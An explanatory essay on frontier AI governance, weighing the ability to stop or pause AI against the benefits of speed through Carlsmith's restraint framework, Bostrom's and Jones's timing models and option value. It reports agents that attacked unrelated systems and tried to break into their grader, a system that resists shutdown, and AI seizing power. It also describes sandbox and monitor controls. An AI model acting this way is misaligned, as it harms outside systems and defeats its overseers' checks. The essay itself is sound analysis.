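# Whether the ability to control and pause advanced AI matters more than the speed of progress

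## What it means to be able to stop, slow or correct AI development

In the debate over the pace of artificial intelligence (AI), people can want both rapid progress and the ability to stop, slow or correct it if it becomes dangerous. The leading AI companies say they aim to build systems that can do anything a human can do, according to *The Problem* (2024) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a nonprofit, expects an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks.

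If having the means to stop AI slows development, or if development moves too fast for people to build those means, they have to decide whether to prioritize control or speed. This is hard to discuss clearly in ordinary language, because "stopping AI" can refer to ending one program or to a treaty between rival states.

### The terms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer's computers adjust during training until the model gives useful output. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Anthropic's newest Claude models are frontier AI in 2026, but the models that led the field in 2023 no longer are. A program that reads chest X-rays is not general-purpose, so it doesn't count, however accurate it is. Superintelligence, which no one has yet built, would outperform the best human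 experts in every domain.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Amodei's example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, such as running code) and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to break into the program that was grading them.

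An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be horrific but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. If AI systems permanently took power from humans, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. A model might design the experiments and write the training code for its successor, which then does the same work faster. Writers differ on how much human involvement the term allows. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI*, describes it as AI systems improving themselves independently. Amodei uses it more loosely for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and in that sense it has already begun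 across the industry.

Controllability is the degree to which people can stop, redirect or correct an AI system, or the process that builds such systems. One of these can be easier than another. For example, a shop may be able to stop its chatbot's conversation within a second but need weeks of retraining to correct its tendency to invent refund rules.

A pause is a temporary halt to some defined part of AI development. If every company agreed to train no model above a set size for six months, while still selling and studying the models it already had, that would pause only large training runs. Pacing is milder and slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". As he describes it, companies take the time they need to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they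 have done so. For example, a company is pacing itself if it could start training its next model in March but waits until June because the evaluators are still testing the present one.

In this debate, an "off switch" means the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development, whether or not anyone uses them. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of its governance research includes in this the ability to shut down unsafe systems and projects, and to verify that no dangerous development is happening anywhere. A simple version might combine a register of where the advanced chips are, a law that lets an official order a data centre to stop a training run, and inspectors to check that it did.

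Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. The term covers both pauses and pacing. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, but he speaks only for himself in the essay.

### Stopping a system, a company and the world

At the smallest scale, stopping AI means stopping a single running system. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* (Hong, 2026) describes a platform that Nvidia released for this purpose in September 2026. Its OpenShell component confines agents to an isolated environment and restricts their access to files, networks and credentials. Sentry, another component, monitors the agents from separate hardware and, according to Nvidia, can quarantine and stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave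 that environment. An Nvidia vice president said the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if frontier laboratories had used it early on to evaluate models.

This kind of stop affects only agents that somebody has put behind the boundary. It also leaves the model unchanged. Other copies can keep running from the same weights, and the developer can launch a new agent a minute later or keep training a stronger successor.

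To stop its whole programme, a company needs managers with the authority to call off training runs and research, and staff who comply. Whether it then falls behind depends on its rivals. Carlsmith uses "burning a lead" for slowing down when a company is far enough ahead to do so without falling behind. A developer with a five-month lead can use up to five months for safety work. If it holds back for longer, or had no lead to begin with, it is "dropping out of the race", though it can still do safety research and share the results. In both cases the other companies keep training, and any danger from their systems remains. The company also cannot switch off copies of its models if outsiders have already downloaded the weights.

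A national government can close part of this gap because its laws bind every company in its territory at the same time, but they do not bind laboratories in other countries. Carlsmith expects restraint to be easier to arrange among companies under one government than among states, which have no comparable authority above them. States do have treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectorates such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and export controls that some of them impose on others. The international level still demands much more than the other two, since MIRI's conditions for a stable long-term halt require it to cover every dangerous kind of AI activity, last, apply worldwide and be enforceable.

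Being able to halt AI development does not guarantee being able to stop a particular AI system. A treaty that ended all large training runs would not, by itself, stop an agent already loose on the internet.

### Carlsmith's three factors

Carlsmith treats capability restraint, the ability to hold back, as one of three "security factors" in developing advanced AI. The second is safety progress, "our ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely", for instance through better methods of shaping what a model aims at. The third is risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be, for example by testing a model for hacking skill before release.

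In an earlier essay, from 2025, Carlsmith connected safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint in a deliberately simple model. Each developer has a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, meaning the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation shows where it ends, and restraint keeps the developer from going past that point. Carlsmith compares this to an expedition into a dark cave, where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. The explorers carry a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak torch (risk evaluation), and they can stand still until they have cleared the patch ahead (restraint).

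A hypothetical example shows how a shortfall in one factor increases what is needed from the others. Suppose a developer's capabilities would grow by 10 points a month without restraint, while the upper limit of its safety range starts 20 points ahead and rises by 6 points a month. The gap shrinks by 4 points a month, so the developer reaches the limit after five months. To stay within the range after that, it must slow its capability growth to 6 points a month, a cut of 40 per cent.

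Now suppose the developer's tests are poor and may place the edge as much as 8 points too far out. To be sure of staying inside it, the developer must act as if it had only 12 points to spare, and slow down after three months instead of five. If it cannot slow down at all, perhaps because its rivals would overtake it, safety research would have to speed up by two-thirds, from 6 points a month to 10, before the five months ran out.

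Safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint can substitute for one another only to a limited extent. Evaluation changes neither the capability frontier nor the range of capabilities that can be developed safely, so a developer that knows exactly where the safe range ends but cannot stop will knowingly go past it. Restraint without safety progress keeps a developer safe only as long as it never builds anything beyond the current safe range. Carlsmith acknowledges that the model leaves out a lot. Capability has many dimensions, and what counts as "safe" depends on the probability of failure one is willing to accept. There are also many developers, each with its own frontier and safe range, and even if one is careful in all three respects, another may not be.

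Restraint also requires a way to resume development. Carlsmith uses "red-lighting" for halting further progress and "green-lighting" for approving the next step once it is suitably safe. On this view, restraint resembles a responsible scaling policy rather than a single long pause. Such a policy is a company's written commitment to have certain safeguards in place before it moves to a given level of capability, so the company decides again at every level whether to proceed.

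### The main positions

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wants the industry to build fast for the benefits and says it needs no new laws. In August 2026 he still said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) recalls in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. But in September he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero. He continues to say that development should go "not faster than we should", but he leaves that judgement to each company.

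Amodei favors pacing AI development. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agrees. In September 2026, he wrote that progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be.

A third group would build the means to stop or slow AI development without using them yet. Carlsmith (March 2026) comes close to this position, calling for "building the brakes" so that people can choose restraint if stronger evidence shows they need it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked for the tools to slow down and for the "option to buy time".

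MIRI wants a pause now. In April 2026, it argued that only a global halt is sufficient, and that it should last until researchers know how to build powerful systems safely. If a halt is not yet politically feasible, MIRI says governments should start with the off switch. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Bernie Sanders is pushing in the US Senate both to force a pause and to outlaw the most advanced AI.

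In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (23 September 2026), Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, called on governments to ban superintelligence outright and immediately. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed in 2025 that developers build "tool AI" instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. This position overlaps with the previous one, since a ban may be permanent or may last only until lawmakers lift it, and Carlsmith counts an earlier plan by Miotti and colleagues among the proposals for a global pause.

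In 2023 an open letter from outside the leadership of the big laboratories called for a pause. Amodei now writes that its central idea "made little sense back then". On Saturday, 12 September 2026, four laboratory heads endorsed pacing AI development, which is less than the halt the letter had asked for, within nine hours by Berkowitz's count. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has its own AI division, wrote "Dario is right", and at half past twelve Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct that evening. Huamani reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined to join them and said that each company should make its own technology safe. President Trump rejected the slowdown within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, as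 Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

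## How much risk reduction makes a year of delay worthwhile

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. If a safe superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, each year of delay would lead to up to 62 million avoidable deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) bases his case for speed mainly on these deaths. He expects a superintelligence that shares human aims to accelerate medicine enough to restore the old and the sick to youthful health.

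Bostrom thinks developing superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. A patient with severe coronary disease may die during the operation, but without it the disease will probably kill them within months. The patient therefore has to weigh how risky the operation is today, how much safer it will become, and how likely they are to die while waiting.

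Delay does other harm besides these deaths. A safe superintelligence might help to prevent wars and engineered pandemics, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. Delay also means forgoing economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) considers a case in which AI raises the growth of consumption per person from 2 per cent a year to 10 per cent. Living standards would then double about every seven years instead of every 35.

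### The break-even rule

A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let R(t) be the probability of catastrophe if developers launch superintelligence t years from now, and let m be the background risk. For an individual, m is the yearly chance of dying of something else while waiting. For humanity, m is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe that AI did not cause.

To enjoy a good outcome, a person has to survive until the launch, which has probability e^(-mt), and the launch has to go well, which has probability 1 − R(t). The chance of both is:

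e^(-mt) × (1 − R(t))

With each year of waiting, the first factor shrinks at the rate m. The second grows if safety work is reducing R. Setting the derivative of the product to zero gives the break-even point, and waiting improves the odds as long as

yearly fall in R > m × (1 − R).

Suppose a launch today has a 20 per cent risk of failure and an 80 per cent chance of success, and 2.5 per cent of people die each year (the background risk). Waiting a year lowers the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 80 to 78 per cent, so safety work must cut the risk by more than 2 percentage points in that year to make the delay worthwhile. With a background risk of 0.75 per cent, it needs to cut only 0.6 points, and with 0.1 per cent, only 0.08. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses the equivalent condition that the best time to launch is when the proportional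 rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background risk.

The rule depends much more on how fast the risk is falling than on how high it is. At a risk of 90 per cent and a background risk of 2.5 per cent, a fall of 0.25 percentage points a year is enough to justify waiting, because a launch with a 10 per cent chance of success is hardly worth hurrying for. But if safety research is achieving nothing, waiting doesn't improve those odds. When the risk is already low, there is little left to remove. At a risk of 1 per cent and a background risk of 0.75 per cent, another year is worthwhile only if it eliminates about three-quarters of the risk.

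The size of m also determines how long to wait. The table shows the results if the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year.

| Background risk per year | Fall in R needed when R is 20% | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, the individual death rate in Bostrom's model | 2 points | 19% | 5 months |
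| 0.75%, the individual death rate that Carlsmith uses | 0.6 points | 6.6% | 10 years |
| 0.1%, the non-AI existential risk that Carlsmith uses | 0.08 points | 0.9% | 29 years |

The simple rule counts only the chance of reaching a good outcome. It leaves out the value of ordinary life in the meantime, which a failed launch would cut short. It also leaves out any difference in the quality of life before and after superintelligence, and discounting, which means valuing a benefit less the later it comes.

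The formulas in Bostrom's appendix allow for all of these. If d is the discount rate, and k is the value of a person's remaining ordinary life as a share of the value of life after a successful launch, the fall in risk has to exceed (m + d)(1 − R − k). Bostrom's figures are 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, a death rate (m) of 2.5 per cent and a risk (R) of 20 per cent. Without discounting, k is then 3 per cent and the required fall is 1.9 percentage points, close to the simple rule.

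Discounting can favour either delay or speed. A discount rate of 3 per cent lowers the required risk reduction to 1.3 points, because the distant centuries count for little and ordinary life makes up more than half the value of the prize. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the requirement rises to 2.9 points, because an impatient person loses more by waiting for the better life.

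Even the fuller rule takes only the next step into account. If safety research would stall for two years and then produce a breakthrough, following the rule could mean launching today even though waiting three years would be better.

### Bostrom's results

Bostrom's paper takes a "person-affecting" view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. It assumes that a failed launch kills everyone at once, and that after a successful one, people of all ages face the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, which implies the life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

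He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. A launch with probability x of killing everyone gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, which exceeds the 40 years expected without a launch as long as x is below 97 per cent. This limit is so high almost entirely because of the assumed length of life. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

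The calculation also gives the same result for a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97 people in every 100, and a footnote in the paper allows the second reading. Many people who would take a desperate gamble with their own lives would refuse to kill most of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries.

The answers are less extreme when people can choose the launch date. These are some of the best delays in the basic model of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which has no discounting and no difference in quality of life.

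| Share of remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
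| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Most of the delays are under ten years. Long ones require a high starting risk and safety progress that is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting. If the starting risk is 99 per cent and halves every year, it falls to about 3 per cent in 4.9 years, after which the deaths from waiting another year would outweigh the gain. With the same starting risk, the best delay is 35.5 years if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, and if it doesn't fall at all, the best choice is never to launch. Even someone who is sure that superintelligence would be deadly today therefore has to estimate how quickly the risk could fall to decide how long to wait.

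Even at the best launch date, the risk of human extinction is often still high. In a version with a 3 per cent discount rate, doubled quality of life and some aversion to risk, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8.4 years and the risk at launch is 20.6 per cent. If the risk halves each year, the best wait is 3.6 years and the risk at launch is 4.2 per cent. Anyone who finds a one-in-five chance of extinction intolerable can accept these calculations but reject the aim of maximising the life-years of people now alive.

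### Hurrying first and pausing later

Safety work may not proceed at a constant rate. Bostrom argues that it will be most productive just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use its abilities to speed up their work.

He models risk as falling at 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, at 25 per cent for the next year, at 5 or 10 per cent for five years after that, and at 2 per cent from then on. In this model, the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years.

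If people can also change when the system arrives, the best choice in the model is often to hurry. In one scenario, the system is ten years away, the risk starts at 20 per cent, and safety work removes 5 per cent of it a year until the system arrives. If the arrival date is fixed, the best pause after it is 3.6 months. If people can choose the date, the best strategy is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This brings the launch forward by 8.7 years.

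This advice depends on an assumed schedule of safety progress. Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur throughout the results because the rate of progress in the schedule drops at those points. The schedule begins with a burst of safety progress that no one has yet observed. The strategy also requires someone who can hold back a finished system for a year or more, but Bostrom puts any developer's current lead at a few months at most. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

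Using test results to decide when to launch can work better than setting a date in advance, provided developers can act on the results. In another version of the model, developers do not know how dangerous the system is, and from time to time they run a test that it fails with a probability equal to its true risk. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, this lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent.

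### Which death rate to use

Bostrom gets a yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent by dividing one by 40, the average number of years he assumes people have left. Carlsmith gets 0.75 per cent by dividing the roughly 60 million deaths a year by a world population of about 8 billion. The rates differ, even though both are for the same people, because the world's population is fairly young. Few people die in any one year now, but the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

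For short delays, Carlsmith's annual death rate of 0.75 per cent is more accurate. A rate of 2.5 per cent would mean about 200 million deaths in the coming year, more than three times what Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day implies. For delays of several decades, 0.75 per cent is too low, because at that constant rate the average person would live another 133 years.

The choice of death rate makes a large difference to the results. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model is eight months. Changing only the death rate, to 0.75 per cent, extends it to about eleven years. In the version with a 3 per cent discount rate and doubled quality of life, the same change extends the best wait from zero to 2.4 years, or from 6.7 to 11 years if the starting risk is 50 per cent. Bostrom's conclusion that modest delays are usually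 best still holds for some settings, but his death rate makes the best delays look shorter than they should be.

Carlsmith replies that several years of delay would probably be worthwhile even for people alive today. He estimates that safety work needs to reduce the risk by only 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on whether one counts individual deaths or existential catastrophes. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve if the starting risk is moderately high, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years", since researchers would solve the easier problems first. This is a judgement about how research will go, not a measurement of how fast the risk is falling, but the low threshold leaves a wide margin. At a starting risk of 20 per cent, a yearly fall of 2 points would barely justify waiting under Bostrom's death rate, but would be more than three times the fall required under Carlsmith's.

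The background risk could also change during the wait. AI tools weaker than superintelligence might reduce deaths from disease, which would make a longer delay easier to justify. They might also help people make biological weapons. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best pause shortens from 1.3 years to 6.6 months if the death rate doubles. In the same scenario with a starting risk of 50 per cent, it lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 years if the death rate falls to the level he expects after superintelligence. Bostrom thinks a sudden change for the worse is more likely than one for the better, because new medicines take years to pass clinical trials and reach most of the world.

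An average also hides how much people differ. At a risk of 20 per cent, the simple rule implies that someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying within the year should accept a delay only if it cuts the risk by at least 8 points. For a healthy 20-year-old, a cut of less than a tenth of a point is enough. People in poverty or constant pain also have less to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom infers that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch earlier than the averages suggest.

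Bostrom considers the view that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. This would make long delays much more attractive, since the old would have little to gain from rushing and the young would have much to lose. He rejects the view because he thinks people tire of the illnesses of old age rather than of life. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

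### Objections to counting life-years

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that the paper leaves out much of what living people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. The patient in the surgery analogy decides whether to have the operation, but in Bostrom's model a planner who adds up years of life decides for everyone, including those who would refuse.

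Bostrom replied that the paper does discuss concern for relatives, and that this concern can favor either more or less delay, because people love their elderly parents as well as their children. He also said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. He regards it as one part of a more complete view, to work out separately before combining it with the rest.

Another commenter thought the stance decided the result in advance, because if only living people matter, and only AI can make them immortal, they should gamble almost everything on AI. The commenter also doubted that governments think this way, pointing to climate policy and to rules for storing nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom answered that governments spend far less on such things than on their present citizens, and often leave later generations with large debts.

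Governments plainly favour the living, but the model goes further and gives no weight to the loss of every later generation. A person who cares a hundred times more about the living than about future people could still refuse a gamble that is acceptable under the model, because so many people may yet be born.

Other commenters raised fates worse than death. For example, a few people who controlled a superintelligence could use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In Bostrom's model, a failed launch means death and has a value of zero. If a failure were instead as bad as a success is good, then at a risk of 20 per cent and a background risk of 2.5 per cent, the fall in risk needed to justify another year's wait would drop from 2 percentage points to 0.75. That figure is only an illustration, but fates worse than death always strengthen the case for waiting if waiting makes them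 less likely.

The paper also treats long life without superintelligence as a secondary case. A commenter asked why it models eight schedules of safety progress but assigns no probability to a breakthrough in ageing research over the next 20 to 40 years. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said it has been slow so far. He added that if AI short of superintelligence could speed up that progress, this would be another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

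### When future people count

In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom looked at delay from an impersonal perspective, which includes everyone who might ever live. He later summarized the paper as showing that even very long delays can be best in theory if they lower existential risk.

For example, suppose civilisation could flourish for a billion years, each equally valuable. Starting a year late would lose a billionth of the total value, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it in expectation. That reduction would be worth ten million years of delay. The deaths that dominate the person-affecting calculation are still a loss, but they are few compared with the number of people who could live later.

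Waiting is still risky on this view, because something else could destroy civilisation first. Carlsmith assumes a risk of 0.1 per cent a year from causes such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, or about 10 per cent over a century. With that figure, the break-even rule gives the 29-year wait in the first table. Waiting could add less risk than this, since the rule assumes that superintelligence removes these other dangers as soon as it arrives, and Carlsmith would not be surprised if the first years after it were dangerous too. It could add much more if AI makes pandemics easier to cause. At a background risk of 1 per cent a year, each further year of delay would have to cut a 20 per cent AI risk by 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile.

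Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations and calls ignoring them a "morally glaring omission". He expects a well-coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for at least several years. But he criticises advocates of restraint who would keep a halt in place until there is a formal proof of safety, or who support one without asking how quickly the risk is falling. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, holding out for near-certainty would add more danger than it removed once the AI risk was a little below 1 per cent.

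Binder was surprised at how easily taking a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole. The same model implies that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. Leaders who are old or ill might therefore want to launch well before doing so is in humanity's interest, even if they have the facts right.

### How much extra growth is worth

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) examines how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

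Economists describe this with a utility function, which converts consumption into well-being, and a number γ that measures how sharply the function bends. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and doubling today's consumption closes half the gap between today's well-being and that ceiling.

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent for every year that people use it, and each year carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth around $250,000, or six times as much. The best time to stop using the AI is when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, ten being the ratio of the growth rate to the annual risk. If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly relative to consumption that this takes 40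 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached one in three. If γ is 2, the best time to stop is after 4.5 years, when people are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

The result is just as sensitive to the level of risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the ratio drops to five, which is below the present value of life, so people should not use the AI at all, even if γ is 1. Jones says that both risk figures are made up.

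The second model has a single risk of extinction at the moment of adoption. Each entry in the table is the highest risk worth taking. In the last column, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
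| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For people who are already well off, growth alone is a poor reason to risk extinction. When γ is 3, even unlimited wealth justifies an extinction risk of at most 2.6 per cent. Jones finds the results for γ near 1 unappealing, and much of the economics literature uses higher values. The poor could reasonably accept more risk, since extra consumption still improves their lives a great deal.

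The ceiling on the value of extra consumption does not apply to longer life, so medical progress is the strongest part of the case for speed in both Jones's and Bostrom's models.

Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces death rates. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not affect death rates, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves them, because every later generation would live longer too. Part of that rise comes from holding the birth rate constant, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. Jones also works through a case with no discounting and a fixed number of births per year, in which doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

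These cutoffs show whether to adopt AI at a given risk, but they leave out the option of waiting for the risk to fall. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can't be reduced further. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses and safety progress to Jones's model. The original calculations of the best pause contained a coding error. In the corrected results from August 2025, a pause was worthwhile for some settings.

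In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks how much it would be worth paying to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's average income. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

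In the main case of the 2025 model, the best spending on AI safety is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which cuts the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Across ten million runs with varied assumptions, the average is 8.1 per cent of GDP, although in a third of the runs the best amount is nothing, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. These figures count only people alive today. If future people equal in number to the present population also count, the figure for the main case rises to 29.5 per cent. A pause is one way of giving up output for safety, and it is worthwhile only if the extra time makes AI safer.

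A pause may also sacrifice less growth in its first years than Jones's 10 per cent scenario suggests. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that the economy depends on "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else until machines can do them too. A computer can invert a matrix quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones therefore expects AI to have only a modest effect on growth over the next decade or two, even if it keeps improving very quickly, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In simulations by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, described in a Princeton summary, explosive growth is possible but arrives about 75 years late.

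Weak links don't delay AI's dangers the way they delay its economic effects, and Jones thinks they may make the dangers arrive sooner. AI has to take over the vast majority of these tasks to transform the economy, but someone with an AI that is superhuman at software engineering could do serious harm by breaking only one link, for instance by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory.

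## Why the ability to stop can have value even if it is never used

The break-even rule assumes that people know in advance how fast the risk from AI will fall. In practice they will learn this as they go, and what they learn helps only if they can still change course. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later, when one knows more, "option value". It gives people a reason to build a way to stop AI development even if they expect never to use it.

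### Keeping a choice open

The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and from the economist Claude Henry, who published a similar result the same year. A typical case is deciding whether to build on wild land when building is irreversible and nobody yet knows how much the land is worth in its natural state.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that farmers could clear for crops. Keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable, such as useful genetic material, and 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it later is worth 140. Suppose that the forest has a 50% chance of containing something valuable, and that clearing it now is worth 200.

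A planner who must decide today will clear the forest, because clearing it is worth 200 and keeping it is worth 190 on average. A planner who can wait until the forest's value is known will keep it in the good case, for 320, and clear it in the bad case, for 140. That averages 230, so waiting is worth 30 more than clearing at once. Even a planner who isn't cautious would prefer to wait, since the calculation uses only averages.

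Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value by comparing a choice made after the news with one made before it:

option value = E[max(keep, clear)] − max(E[keep], E[clear])

E stands for the average over everything the planner might learn, and "clear" means clearing later. In the forest example, this value is 230 − 190 = 40. It can never be negative, because someone who chooses after the news can always make the same choice as before. It is zero if no news is coming or if the planner can no longer act on the news. Fisher stresses that waiting has value only because people learn, and that what they learn has value only because they are still free to use it.

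Economists have few good measurements of how large option value is. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests are worth to other countries. By contrast, 158 people surveyed about cleaning up a lake in Iowa valued the chance to spend another year learning at more than three-quarters of what they would pay, on average, for the improvement.

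In AI, the irreversible step might be publishing a model's weights or launching a superintelligence that resists shutdown. A pause keeps people's options open by delaying that step. An off switch makes the step easier to reverse, so it may be useful even while development continues at full speed. Carlsmith argues that refusing to prepare for restraint amounts to saying "our plan is to die" in any realistic future where humanity needs restraint to survive.

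### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a dilemma that people often face in controlling technology. Early on, they can easily change a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his description of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then, companies have invested in the technology and the public relies on it.

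Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that let them correct mistakes easily, rather than try to forecast better. For example, a system of many small units is easier to change than a few huge plants with specialised equipment. By the same logic, people should build an off switch for AI before they know whether they need one.

The dilemma is often less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. For example, regulators started cleaning up car exhaust only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but still caught up. Regulators tend to do well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine's fumes have the same chemistry as an old one's, or when engineers can build precautions into equipment and routines, as in civil aviation. Risks are harder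 to manage when the mechanism is new, when they depend on how people respond, or when the technology is a broad and loosely defined set of capabilities.

Frontier AI has all three of the difficult features. But Carlsmith points out that it also depends on large amounts of compute from a specific supply chain, which governments can control. Even so, catching up late works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor permanent. Winter and Bullock start *Radical Optionality* from the related "pacing problem", that technology often changes faster than law. They conclude that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should favour radical efforts to keep society's options open.

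### How fast to adopt a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents a formal model of this problem, in which each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and the damage is greater the more capable it has become. If the disaster happens, some sectors can go back to the old technology and others can't. A school system, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after they proved harmful to learning.

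Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it strikes at random at a rate λ, so every quiet year is mildly good news. The probability μ that a disaster lies ahead then changes according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

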